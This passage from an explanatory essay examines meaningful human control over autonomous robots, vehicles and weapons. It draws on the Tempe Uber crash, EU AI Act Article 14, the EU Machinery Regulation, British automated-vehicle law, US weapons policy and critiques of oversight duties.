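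On this account, a robot can be under meaningful human control without anyone watching it, and having a person approve its every move does not guarantee that control. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software failed the tracking condition because it did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Tracing is harder to judge, because Uber's engineers knew about the one-second delay before braking, but the company had no manager responsible only for the risks of testing on public roads.

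### Can anyone measure it?

One objection is that the account gives no way to measure either condition. A taxi's passenger wants to arrive quickly, its owner wants low costs and a pedestrian wants to cross safely, so someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant. Understanding also comes in degrees. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) identifies an ambiguity in the account and tries to resolve it to make the account easier for designers to use.

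In 2023, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that engineers could check. Designers should specify the morally sensitive situations in which the system may operate. People and machines should have compatible representations of the task and of each other. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which is close to a direct remedy for the moral crumple zone. Finally, the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are responsible.

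A fire service could test parts of this. For example, testers could run 20 pairs of searches, where the two searches in each pair differ in one morally important fact, such as whether there is a dummy behind the door. They would check whether the robot changes its behaviour when it should, and whether the firefighter predicted what it would do. If the robot responded correctly in 18 pairs but the firefighter predicted only 11, the robot would be tracking the reasons fairly well, but she wouldn't understand it well enough to answer for it.

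Someone would still have to set a pass mark, and the testers' choice of situations could determine the result. The test also cannot show whether anyone accepts responsibility. But it could reveal, before an accident, that a person who is supposed to be in control cannot predict what the robot will do.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The maker must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not fall on the employee who watches the machine.

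Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the maker must enable people to be aware of this tendency. Meeting this modest requirement may not prevent accidents. On Volvo's test track, some drivers crashed despite explicit instructions about the system's limits.

The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some in policing and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety laws.

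From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, as well as alerts about present or impending danger. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

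The maker has to build all of this before selling the machine, so a company cannot comply just by telling someone to pay attention. But a strict reading of the rule might force the basement robot to stop as soon as its link drops, even if the robot is blocking the only way out. The regulation does not cover ordinary road vehicles or weapons.

### British law and the supervised robotaxi

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victims if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was negligent. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

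However, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Since 3 September 2026, people in London have been able to book Uber rides in cars driven by Wayve's software, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that the safety driver's duty to supervise appears to rule out this route to compensation. A victim might instead have to prove that the driver was negligent or the product was defective. This is one law firm's opinion, and the firm adds that the answer depends on the driver's duties and the car's operating mode, not just on whether someone is in the driver's seat.

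If the firm is right, adding a supervisor makes it harder for a victim to get compensation and gives the victim's lawyer a reason to look for the supervisor's mistakes, though a supervisor might still make the ride safer.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in separating the person's responsibility from the machine's actions. Once the government has authorised a car's self-driving feature, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the feature is on. They must take over if the car gives a proper signal to do so, and the company behind the feature is accountable to the regulator for how the car drives itself. The government plans to have all the regulations in place in late 2027.

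### Weapons

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise this judgment beforehand, by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets.

The people who authorise or operate such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The department must test the weapon realistically, train its operators and give them controls they can readily understand. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some human-supervised systems are exempt from this review if they defend bases or vehicles against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. Yet the Patriot shootdowns of 2003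 showed that a supervisor may be able to do little in such a system.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons, but had not agreed on binding rules by October 2026. The group running the talks was asked to propose elements of a possible agreement to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Its drafts have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In late 2025, more than 150 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

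### Does a duty of oversight make anyone safer?

Critics say that requiring a human overseer shifts the blame without making the machine safer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims there is no evidence that such oversight works. That claim is too strong, because supervisors do sometimes correct a machine's failures, as a Lion Air crew did the day before the airline's fatal 737 MAX flight.

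Green made the argument more carefully in 2022, after reviewing policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable while moving responsibility to front-line staff. He studied software that advises officials and did not study robots, but a robot's supervisor usually has less time than those officials. A Financial Times column, republished in The Straits Times as *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, adds that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it.

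Defenders can reply that a duty changes what companies build and whom they employ, but that depends on who pays for failures. Suppose a second operator costs a company £40,000 a year per car and reduces the expected cost of crashes from £60,000 to £10,000. If the company pays for all the harm, it saves £50,000 in crash costs, which is more than the second operator costs, so it should hire one. If half of the crash costs fall on the first operator or the victims, the company saves only £25,000 and will leave the first operator alone in the car. She cannot correct this because she has no power to hire anyone.

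Uber's response to the Tempe crash gives the defenders some support. The company went back to two operators, monitored them more closely, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. But it made these changes under pressure from investigators, publicity and the loss of permission to test in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator later, so her punishment cannot have caused the changes. The charge may still have discouraged other operators from using their phones.

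A duty of oversight is therefore most likely to add safety if it requires companies to do what the supervisor cannot, and if someone checks that they have done it. An inspector can check whether a machine runs with its supervisory function switched off, but it is much harder to check whether oversight is "effective" under the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system well enough. Without such standards, a company could comply on paper with a training course and a stop button. Regulators could instead ask for the results of drills with planted failures, including how often supervisors caught them.

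The same division could apply after the gas explosion. If the firefighter had ignored a clear warning on her tablet, she would be partly responsible. The manufacturer should be responsible for a factory setting that it never explained, and the fire service for sending her out alone with two robots that it had not tested.
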